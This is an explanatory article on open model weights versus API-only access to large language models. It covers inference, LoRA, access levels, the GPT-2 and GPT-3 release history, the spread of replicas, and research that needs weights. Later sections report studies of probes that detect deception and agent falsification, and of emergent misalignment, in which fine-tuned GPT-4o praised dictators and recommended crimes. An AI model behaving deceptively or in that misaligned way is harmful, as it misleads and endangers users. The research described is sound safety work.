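# Open model weights and API-only access to large language models: why people want the weights, and how they spread after GPT-3

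## What are model weights, and what kinds of access to a model are there?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learned in training, usually billions of them. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan for which numbers the program multiplies and adds, they determine what the model does. A developer can publish the weights, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, or keep them on its servers and answer requests sent over the internet through an application programming interface, or API. OpenAI published the weights of its model GPT-2 in 2019 but kept those of the much larger GPT-3 private in 2020. Since then, some developers have published their weights, others have kept them private, and some have chosen arrangements in between.

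### How text passes through a model

BLOOM, a model from 2022, is a good example because its developers documented it thoroughly. BigScience, the research collaboration that trained it on a French public supercomputer, reports that it has 176,247,271,424 parameters (BigScience, 2022).

The program first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. BLOOM's list has 250,680 entries. For each token the program looks up a row of 14,336 numbers, and these rows then pass through 70 layers, one after another. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the row for each later one, and a second step changes each row separately. Both steps consist mostly of multiplying the rows by large tables (matrices) of weights. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

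After the last layer, the program turns the final row into one score for every token on the list. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program can take the most likely token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before calculating the probabilities makes the draw more or less predictable. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the most likely token in this example rises to 87%. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Running a finished model like this is called inference.

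Someone reading a chatbot's reply sees very little of the computation behind it. For each token the reader sees, BLOOM produces about 250,000 logits and about a million activations, counting only the output of each layer.

### What training and fine-tuning change

Training sets the weights. The training program runs the model on a stretch of text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. BigScience trained BLOOM this way on 366 billion tokens in a little under four months, using 384 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation). It estimated the cost at the equivalent of $2–5 million in cloud computing.

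Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the finished weights and uses far fewer examples than the original training, usually ones that show a particular task or style. When the further training uses large amounts of general text, it is usually called continued pretraining. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) note in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that no specific quantity of data separates the two.

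Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory because the training program has to hold several extra numbers for each one. A BLOOM checkpoint with these extras is 2.3 terabytes, about seven times the weights alone. Each fine-tuned version is also as big as the original model, so keeping fifty of them takes fifty times the storage.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way. Their hunch was that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, therefore leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

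W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank r is 16, then B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and their product has the same shape as W. The constant α scales this product when it is added to W. B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only A and B. W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries, while A and B together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many.

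Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, ran the method on GPT-3 itself. Using a rank of 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer, they shrank the file for one fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. They found the results as good as full fine-tuning or better. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments on Llama and Qwen models by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of its small matrices. LoRA is therefore much better suited to fine-tuning than to continued pretraining.

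A and B are useless without W. But one server can hold a single copy of W alongside many customers' pairs of A and B, so a provider can sell fine-tuning cheaply without releasing the weights.

### How much memory the weights need

A machine that runs a model has to keep the weights somewhere it can reach quickly, normally in the memory of its GPUs. The rule that Hugging Face, the company behind the main website for sharing models, gives for their size is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. BLOOM's weights take 16 bits each, or 2 bytes, and 176 billion × 2 bytes is 352 GB. (In gibibytes, units of 2³⁰ bytes, that is about 328 GiB, which probably explains why BigScience's own page has 329.)

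The A100, the data-centre GPU on which BigScience trained BLOOM, has up to 80 GB of memory. Five would just hold the model's weights, leaving little room for activations. Hugging Face's *Incredibly Fast BLOOM Inference with DeepSpeed and Accelerate* calls eight the most efficient arrangement. Fewer GPUs can run the model by keeping part of it in ordinary memory and moving it across as needed, but users who tried this with two A100s reported 15 seconds per token, compared with about 10 milliseconds on eight.

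Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, is a more practical way to save memory. At 8 bits, BLOOM takes 176 GB and runs on four A100s, somewhat more slowly. Quantisation can also make small models fit on a home computer. A model with 12 billion parameters needs 24 GB at 16 bits and 6 GB at 4 bits. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, one of its downloadable models, Google lists 26.7 GB and 6.7 GB because it includes an allowance for overhead. It also offers 4-bit files for consumer graphics cards. Long prompts need additional memory.

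Rounding the weights can make a model worse. To counter this, Google simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns to compensate for it. "Mixture of experts" models use only some of their weights for each token, but all the weights still have to be in memory. One Gemma 4 model, for example, uses 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time.

### The levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven, from models that no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo, to weights, data and code that anyone may use without restriction. The table here starts from the chat page and adds two levels to the report's list, for APIs that return probabilities and for weights that only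 approved applicants receive.

| Level | What the user sees | What the user can change | What the user can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Replies | The prompt, and any settings on the page | The conversation |
| API | Replies, delivered to the user's own program | The prompt, standing instructions, some sampling settings | The replies |
| API with logits | Also the probabilities of a few likely tokens | The same | The replies and probabilities |
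| Fine-tuning API | Replies from a customised version | Also the weights, indirectly, by supplying examples | The examples and replies; the new weights stay with the provider |
| Gated weights | All weights, activations and logits | Anything, within the agreement | A copy, on the developer's terms |
| Open weights | The same, for anyone | Anything, within the licence | A copy that nobody can recall |
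| Open source | Also the training code and adequate information about the data | Also the training recipe | All of it, with the right to share it |

The term "API with logits" slightly overstates what users get. These services normally return log probabilities, which are the logits minus a constant that is the same for every candidate token, and they return them for only a handful of the many candidates. The difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits (at a temperature of 1). OpenAI's API reference page, *Create a model response*, lists log probabilities as an option, and Dong (2025) announced the same for Google's Gemini models in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*.

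Neither company offers them on every model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", meaning models that work through intermediate steps before they reply. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user reports getting probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but none from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are users' reports about particular models, but they illustrate how moving to another model can leave an API customer with less information. OpenAI's API can also return a model's intermediate reasoning in encrypted form, which a customer can store and send back with the next request but cannot read.

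The biggest step in the table is from a fine-tuning API to gated weights. In the rows above that step, users send text and get text back, and they depend on what the provider continues to offer. From gated weights down, users have the file itself, so they can record any activation, compute every logit and retrain the model by any method their hardware can run.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes gated downloads from non-gated ones, which are open to anyone. With a gated download, the developer controls who receives a copy, but then has to rely on the agreement with the recipient because it has no technical means of getting the copy back. Open weights pose the same problem on a larger scale. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a website can delete its copy of a model, but not the copies people have already made.

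### Open weights and open source

Most downloadable models are only open-weight, though people often call them all "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, says that an AI system, like software, is open source only if people are free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. It argues that weights alone cannot provide these freedoms, because they are the result of training and don't show how the developer produced them. It also wants the training code and the dataset, or a full description of the data where the law prevents sharing it.

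Hardly any well-known model passes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the information about data that the definition asks for. There are exceptions elsewhere, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together. But users have been moving the other way. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed downloads from Hugging Face and found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of them in 2022 and 39% in 2025. (Their count includes image and speech models as well as language models.)

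A restrictive licence can also keep a model from counting as open source. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive conditions, and with code for running them but not for training them. Google allows "responsible commercial use" of Gemma. In Bengio and colleagues' table, BLOOM falls just short of open source only because its licence restricts what people may do with it. BigScience published BLOOM's weights, code, details of the data, and copies of the model saved every 5,000 steps during training. Because terms vary, a company that wants to build on a downloadable model has to read that model's licence.

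How much the missing data matters depends on what someone wants to do. Miller and colleagues surveyed research that used eight families of open-weight models, none with openly available pretraining data, and found researchers teaching the models new languages, compressing them and tracing how they arrive at a prediction. The Open Source Initiative's claim that open weights limit outside contributions to "superficial fine-tuning" therefore seems too strong. But someone who wants to know where a bias came from, or to repeat the training, is much worse off without the data.

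Users don't have to download an open-weight model to use it, because developers and hosting companies also offer such models through websites and APIs. The opposite of an open-weight model is therefore an API-only model, which outsiders can reach only through servers that its developer runs or authorises. BLOOM's page on Hugging Face includes commands for setting up a server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. On OpenRouter, a service that passes API requests on to many different models, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count. A customer there may see no more of the model than a customer of an API-only one does. But where the licence allows it, several companies can host the same weights, and a customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can move to another or download the weights.

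## Why was an API not enough for people who wanted GPT-3?

The argument over access began with GPT-2, the year before GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of web text. In February 2019, it announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

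OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time, with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI wanted each pause to give people time to look for misuse before the next release. But by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

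OpenAI explained in *GPT-2 1.5B release* why it took the last step and released the full weights. Readers surveyed by Cornell University had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, although another partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. The staged release kept the full weights private for about nine months. It probably couldn't have kept the capability private for much longer, because several groups were able to train their own copies.

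### GPT-3 behind an API

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published the paper describing it in May 2020 and opened an API on 11 June, without releasing any weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so big and expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used a download. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but could not adjust access to a model once it had released the weights. When OpenAI later described the decision in a comment to the US government, it quoted the arguments about money and misuse, but not the one about size. The size argument was the one outsiders could test, by building a model of similar size and seeing who managed to run it.

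At first, many people who wanted GPT-3 couldn't use it. The API opened as a private beta with a waiting list. Tens of thousands of people applied to a separate programme for academics, but OpenAI started it with "a very limited number of researchers" and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. A company that wanted to put GPT-3 in a product had to pass a review before launch, and OpenAI looked most closely at products that would let users generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

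By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). In November, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries, but it still reviewed applications before they went live and monitored use. It also banned some legal kinds of content, such as adult material and political campaigning, partly because its filters could not reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones. Customers could generate only a limited amount of text and had to apply to raise their quotas.

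OpenAI also introduced fine-tuning in 2021, starting with a test version announced in *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, a forum post from around July. Any API user could fine-tune the three smaller GPT-3 models, but had to ask for access to the largest, Davinci. OpenAI opened the service to all API customers on 14 December. Its announcement, *Customizing GPT-3 for your application* (2021), reported that one customer had raised its share of correct outputs from 83% to 95%. AIwire's *GPT-3 Made Better* (2021) quotes Rachel Lim, the engineer who led the project, as saying that people had been "clamoring for fine-tuning for a while".

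By the end of 2021, OpenAI had dealt with two of the most obvious complaints, the wait for access and the lack of customisation, but it had not let anyone outside the company look at the model itself. A member of its policy team told the researcher Toby Shevlane that outsiders could not remove layers from GPT-3, inspect its activations or fine-tune it without restrictions.

### The models people could download instead

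Several groups set out to build something like GPT-3 and give away the weights.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Release | Who could download it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | 2021 | Anyone |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | 2021 | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | February 2022 | Anyone, under a permissive licence |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 | Approved researchers, for non-commercial research |
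| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 | Anyone, with restrictions on use |

EleutherAI started in July 2020, a month after the API opened, as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in public. Stella Biderman, one of its leading researchers, told the US Senate that its founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release the technology stifled innovation and research on the model's capabilities, limitations and biases. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, said in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* that he wanted academics and others with little money to be able to study these models, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

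EleutherAI defended its release plan most fully in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. It argued that some safety research requires access to the model itself, especially interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model's internal computations produce its output. EleutherAI reasoned that models the size of GPT-3 seemed safe enough to study, because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, and that it was better to start before more dangerous models appeared. It added that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

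It also thought that withholding the weights achieved very little, because the GPT-3 paper had already done more than 99% of the damage by showing that a simple method and enough money would produce such a model. It argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build one, almost anyone could. Well-funded companies did build their own, some of them quickly, but the volunteers never matched GPT-3. Their GPT-NeoX-20B took about 9.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, roughly 30% of what GPT-3 took, and performed worse.

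EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters because it was short of GPUs, according to Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, was lending the group GPUs for free, and Black thought the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if the company had lent more. Black later put the chance at 40–50%. Biderman also described the group as short of computing power, and thought it was probably a bit lucky that the run succeeded after so little testing.

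Meta had far more money. Its researchers set out to replicate GPT-3, and said they wanted to make research on such models reproducible and bring more people into it. They let anyone download versions of their model, OPT, with up to 66 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for the full OPT-175B, and the form asked about their previous publications.

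OPT-175B scored about two percentage points below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, with few or no examples in the prompt. Most of the GPT-3 scores in that comparison were ones OpenAI had published in 2020. OpenAI had since improved the models behind its API, so OPT was probably further behind what a paying customer could use in 2022.

BLOOM came out two months later and did not require an application. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the BigScience collaboration, and French research agencies gave about €3 million for computing. BigScience's stated purpose was to make public research on large language models possible, and it also wanted a model that worked in many languages. English made up about 30% of BLOOM's training data, compared with 93% of GPT-3's.

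### How the capability spread

Ben Cottier, then a research fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to explain this history in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, most of which dates from 2022. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was "dense", meaning that it uses all its weights for every token, and if its developers had used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it to predict text one token after another. GPT-NeoX-20B falls just short of the required number of operations.

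Cottier surveyed every candidate he could find up to September 2022, and thirteen qualified, including GPT-3. He studied nine models in detail, two of which fell short of GPT-3 but were interesting for other reasons. The project took about 500 hours and drew on public documents and interviews or emails with around 30 experts. Cottier acknowledges that many of the estimates span a factor of ten and that the conclusions generalise from a few cases of one kind of technology.

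He focused on three ways for an organisation to get hold of a model like GPT-3:

- **Incremental research:** it makes a fairly small change to an existing method and trains a model that is as good or better.
- **Replication:** it trains a model with the same architecture from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's performance.
- **Open publication:** it downloads a model that the developer has made available.

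(He also looked for cases of two groups independently having the same idea, and found that this had mattered little. Leaks and theft were outside the study.)

For two years, GPT-3-like models spread mainly through incremental research. DeepMind had trained Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. By spring 2022, companies including Google, Microsoft, Baidu, South Korea's Naver and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs had also trained GPT-3-like models. Cottier counted nine such models before OPT, and none of their developers had made the weights widely available.

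Meta replicated GPT-3 and shared the result as OPT, and open publication then became the main way people got the weights of GPT-3-like models. Soon more people could get OPT's weights than had ever trained a GPT-3-like model of their own. But whether OPT counts as a replication depends on the 2% threshold, which it only just met and which Cottier admitted was somewhat arbitrary. Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer call OPT a successful replication.

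Cottier was 80% confident that nobody could freely download a GPT-3-like model before BLOOM in July 2022. If that is right, holding back the weights worked much better for GPT-3 than for GPT-2. Several groups had copied GPT-2 within six months, whereas OPT took 23 months to copy GPT-3. Cottier attributes the difference to the computation needed to train GPT-3, which was about a hundred times as much as for GPT-2, and to OpenAI not releasing even the small versions.

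### What a replica cost, and who could run it

Cottier's best guess was that building a replica of GPT-3 from scratch would take $13 million of computing, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between $4 million and $36 million. The range is so wide partly because the price depends heavily on who does the work. His model of the computing budget B can be written as

B = K × Q × P × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final training run, and P is the list price per operation if the rented GPUs ran at their theoretical top speed. U is the fraction of that speed the team gets, and D is the fraction of the list price it pays. K is the total computing for the project, including tests and failed attempts, divided by the computing for the final run.

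For GPT-3, Q is about 3.14 × 10²³, and Q × P is about $820,000 with A100 GPUs at Google's prices. A top lab with its own hardware might have U = 0.5, D = 0.3 and K = 2, and would need just under $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its GPUs might have U = 0.3, D = 0.63 and K = 5, and would need about $8.6 million for the same model. Cottier calls the formula too simple, and his rounded figures were $2 million for the top lab and $10 million for the less experienced team.

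The GPT-3 project cost an estimated $49 million and the OPT project an estimated $6 million, including experiments. The final training runs alone cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT. Most of the drop came from better GPUs, and free software for training large models made the work easier.

The cost of matching GPT-3 fell again after March 2022, when DeepMind researchers published evidence that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Training a model takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each training token. For GPT-3 that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Using the DeepMind results, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion training tokens should predict text about as well as GPT-3, for a third of the computation. By December 2022 he thought a group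 like EleutherAI could probably match GPT-3, if it could collect enough text.

Running a finished model cost much less than training one, but it still took skill. Cottier estimated that about 5,000 people in the world could download BLOOM and get it working on rented GPUs. His 90% range was 100 to 45,000, so this is little more than an educated guess. He expected most users to prefer an API that somebody else had set up, even though a rented machine in constant use would cost much less per word than OpenAI's API. This partly supports OpenAI's argument about size, because running BLOOM took unusual skills and access to eight expensive GPUs, though it didn't take a large company.

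Cottier originally estimated that the computing for even the largest worthwhile use of a GPT-3-like model would cost only 20% as much as the computing to develop it. He withdrew that claim in February 2023 because he had badly underestimated how heavily people would use the most successful models. He now thought that running those models takes much more computing in total than developing them. Part of his evidence was that Facebook devoted about 70% of its AI power capacity to running models, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. He still thought training was the bigger barrier, because a developer has to pay for it up front, while a service can start small and grow.

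The correction also changes how much free weights save different users. A university group that runs a few experiments saves nearly the whole cost of having the model, while a company with millions of users saves the training cost but still has to pay the larger cost of running the model.

### Did people want the weights, or a model of their own?

Cottier concluded that the lack of access to GPT-3's weights had created enough demand for them that several organisations spent millions of dollars making similar models more widely available. His cost estimate for OPT and the French grant for BLOOM do add up to more than $9 million, but it is less clear that the missing weights were the reason for all this spending.

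If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in 2020, EleutherAI would have had little reason to start, since its founders came together to replicate that model. Meta might also have saved the money it spent training a model of that size, but its engineers would have missed the chance to learn how to train one, which they could not have learned by downloading the weights. BigScience would still have had good reasons to go ahead, because it did not want a model trained almost entirely on English.

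EleutherAI's sponsors also supported it for prestige and practice, rather than to get GPT-3's weights. CoreWeave planned to buy GPUs and rent them to people training large models, but it had no specialists to tell it what those customers would need. EleutherAI tested the hardware and in return trained its model for free. Google had earlier lent the group its own AI chips, apparently to test and advertise them.

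Most of the organisations that built GPT-3-like models didn't share them at all. AI21 Labs, which had raised a reported $34.5 million before it announced its model, sold access through its own API. Microsoft licensed GPT-3 for use in all its products in September 2020, as AIwire reported, but still trained a larger model with the chipmaker NVIDIA the following year. Cottier considered wanting to build their own products the most obvious motive for AI companies. He also thought publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up the development of similar models, and much of that publicity came from people showing on Twitter what they had done with the API. So the API created some of the demand for alternatives by letting people see how good the model was.

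The money is also weak evidence of how many people wanted to use the weights, because a few organisations spent it. Hugging Face reported about 15,000 downloads of BLOOM in the month to 10 October 2022, but a download doesn't mean that anyone got the model running. Cottier estimated that between 10 and 1,000 people would ever run BLOOM independently and use it for something. OpenAI's API already had tens of thousands of developers a year and a half earlier.

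Demand for the weights of a model as large as GPT-3 was therefore probably real but narrow in 2022. By then, most people who wanted to generate text or customise a model for a product could do so through the API. The strongest unmet demand came from researchers, like those at EleutherAI, who wanted to study the model's internals and couldn't do that from its replies.

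## What can researchers do with weights that they cannot do through an API?

In published research, people have used open weights more often for fine-tuning than for looking inside a model. Miller and colleagues, whose study came out in October 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), chose eight families of models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. They searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named one of these families in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each. Of these 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. (Some papers came up under more than one family. Without repeats, the numbers are 516 and 242.)

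| Use | Share of the 258 papers | What researchers do | Can they do it through an ordinary API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Train the model further for a task or subject | Only by the provider's methods |
| Examination | 27% | Study weights, activations or architecture | Barely |
| Compression | 27% | Make the model smaller or cheaper to run | No |
| Modification | 16% | Change the model in other ways, for example to handle longer texts | No |
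| Continued pretraining | 8% | Train it on large amounts of general text | No |
| Combination | 8% | Merge models or join their parts | No |
| Hardware tests | About 1% | Measure how the model runs on particular chips | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. Most of the fine-tuning papers taught a model something new. Researchers at Ohio State University, for example, fine-tuned several open-weight models on chemistry, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Other papers introduced new fine-tuning methods, which researchers couldn't have tried on a service that offers only the provider's own methods.

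For comparison, Miller and colleagues collected 137 papers that used closed models. In the 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, researchers only prompted the model, that is, they sent it text and worked with the replies. In the other eight, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. The CSET team found those eight only by searching specifically for such papers.

The study shows the range of things people do once they have the weights, but its numbers are a poor measure of how often research needs them. The team excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model, and many of the other rejected papers mentioned a model without using it, so 258 out of 557 is not a useful rate. The sample also ends in 2024, leans towards highly cited papers, and misses any paper that used a model without naming it in the title or abstract.

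A closed model is often the better choice for prompting, because the strongest models are usually closed and a researcher can use one without renting GPUs or setting anything up. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, are generally sceptical of research on closed models, but they accept it for showing that some system can do a thing at all and for producing answers that people can check, such as mathematical proofs.

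They also describe a simple experiment that most APIs rule out, even though it doesn't require access to the activations. The model is given a sentence about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that understands the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water". With the weights, a researcher can compute both probabilities and compare them, but an API that returns only the few most likely tokens may include neither word. Asking the model which ending makes more sense is a different test, and earlier research suggests that this test favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

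### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Suppose a researcher wants to detect made-up answers. The simplest method, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as its baseline, goes like this:

1. Collect questions with the model's answers, and label each answer as correct or made up.
2. Run the model on each question and answer, and save the activation h at one layer and one token, such as a token near the end of the answer.
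3. Find a list of numbers w, as long as h, for which p = σ(w·h) comes out close to 1 for made-up answers and close to 0 for correct ones. Here w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. Test the probe on answers that played no part in step 3.

The model itself doesn't change. For BLOOM, w would have only 14,336 entries. An ordinary API never returns h, so a customer could do every step except step 2.

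Probes this simple can work well. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measured them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random made-up answer higher than a random correct one. On the hardest of four tests, the probes reached 0.904 to 0.925, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They beat detectors that sample the model repeatedly, the simplest of which need only its replies. More elaborate probes added at most 0.01. A probe can also run while the model is writing. The one in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) gives each token a probability of belonging to an invented name or fact.

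How well a probe works depends on the model's size, though. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of Gemini, a closed model, working as an agent. Gemini's activations weren't available, so the experiment fed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and read that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. But with a threshold that set off false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the transcripts with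 falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The probe also measures how GLM processes the text, which may differ from what happened inside Gemini when it wrote it.

### Changing behaviour by adding a vector

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some piece of information. It doesn't show that the model uses it. To find out, researchers change the activation while the model is running and see whether the behaviour changes too. This is called steering, and the usual formula is

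h' = h + αv

where v is a list of numbers as long as h, and α sets how strongly to add it.

A researcher can get v by comparing two kinds of text. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) started with 50 prompts, each with one harmful and one harmless response. For every response, it averaged the activations at a given layer over all the tokens. It then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one for each prompt, averaged the 50 differences, and scaled the result to length 1. A researcher can then push the model towards the behaviour with a positive α or away from it with a negative one.

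It is also possible to delete whatever part of the activation points along v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), while deletion gives (0, 4). Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

Customers of an ordinary API can't do this, because the API doesn't give them the activations they need to compute v, and even if somebody gave them v, they couldn't add it between two layers.

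Steering doesn't always work. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect hallucinations, but the kind of steering it tested did not correct them. The meaning of v can also be unclear. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* warns that the harmful and harmless responses may differ in subject or style, and that v will pick up those differences too.

### Compressing a model and merging two

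Researchers who study compression measure how much of a model they can discard before it gets noticeably worse. The simplest form of quantisation starts by finding the largest weight in a block. If that is 0.7 and each weight may use 4 bits, a program can store the weights as whole numbers from −7 to 7 and multiply them by 0.1 to recover approximate values. A weight of 0.37 is stored as 4 and recovered as 0.4. The researchers then compare the rounded model with the original on a set of tests. Miller and colleagues describe a study that applied various quantisation methods to Llama 3 and found that its performance dropped significantly under extreme compression.

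Another approach removes weights altogether, which is called pruning, and then trains what is left to imitate the original. Researchers at NVIDIA used it to shrink a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion, and a Llama 3.1 model from 8 billion to 4 billion. The imitation step is a form of distillation. In a common version, the training program adjusts the small model to reduce

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

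where pᵢ is the probability that the large model gives to token i, and qᵢ is the probability that the small model gives to it. The sum runs over every token on the list, so each position in the text teaches the small model about all the alternatives as well as the chosen word.

An API customer can't round or remove weights that stay on somebody else's server. The customer can still do a limited form of distillation by training a small model on the large one's replies. But a reply shows just one token at each position, and an API that returns log probabilities adds only a handful of alternatives.

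Compression also lets researchers run other experiments on less hardware. *PARALLAX* (2026) used 4-bit versions of models with 70 billion parameters to read their activations on a single GPU. But compression can cause errors. For one combination of model and test, the 4-bit version produced activations that weren't valid numbers, and the experiment had to be rerun at 8 bits.

Merging is easier to describe than any of this. Take two models with the same architecture and average each pair of matching weight matrices:

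W = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂

Merging two models with λ = 0.5 averages their weights, so a weight that is 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.6. This usually makes sense only if both models started from the same weights, since otherwise the same position in the two matrices may serve unrelated functions. A merge needs no training and very little computation, though more complicated methods exist.

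Miller and colleagues describe a team that tried three ways of merging a general model with one specialised in biology. After some additional fine-tuning, the merged models did about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular medical tests. API customers can't merge models this way because they don't have the weights of either model. Even someone who has paid to fine-tune two versions of the same closed model can't average their weights unless the provider offers to do it.

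### Emergent misalignment at three levels of access

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to coding. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions that it had registered in advance.

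The team also ran two controls, described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code presented as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

A fine-tuning API was enough for all of this, because the team only had to vary the examples and read the replies. The result is the kind of existence proof that Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models can provide, and it concerned a model that many people were using. But the API could not show what had changed inside GPT-4o, and it made it hard to study when the misalignment appeared during training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models and saved a copy every five steps. Where misalignment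 appeared, the last safe copy had already learned 93% of the coding task on average, so stopping early usually avoided the problem with little loss of learning. They say OpenAI's service doesn't give customers such copies. With GPT-4o, they tried a much lower learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

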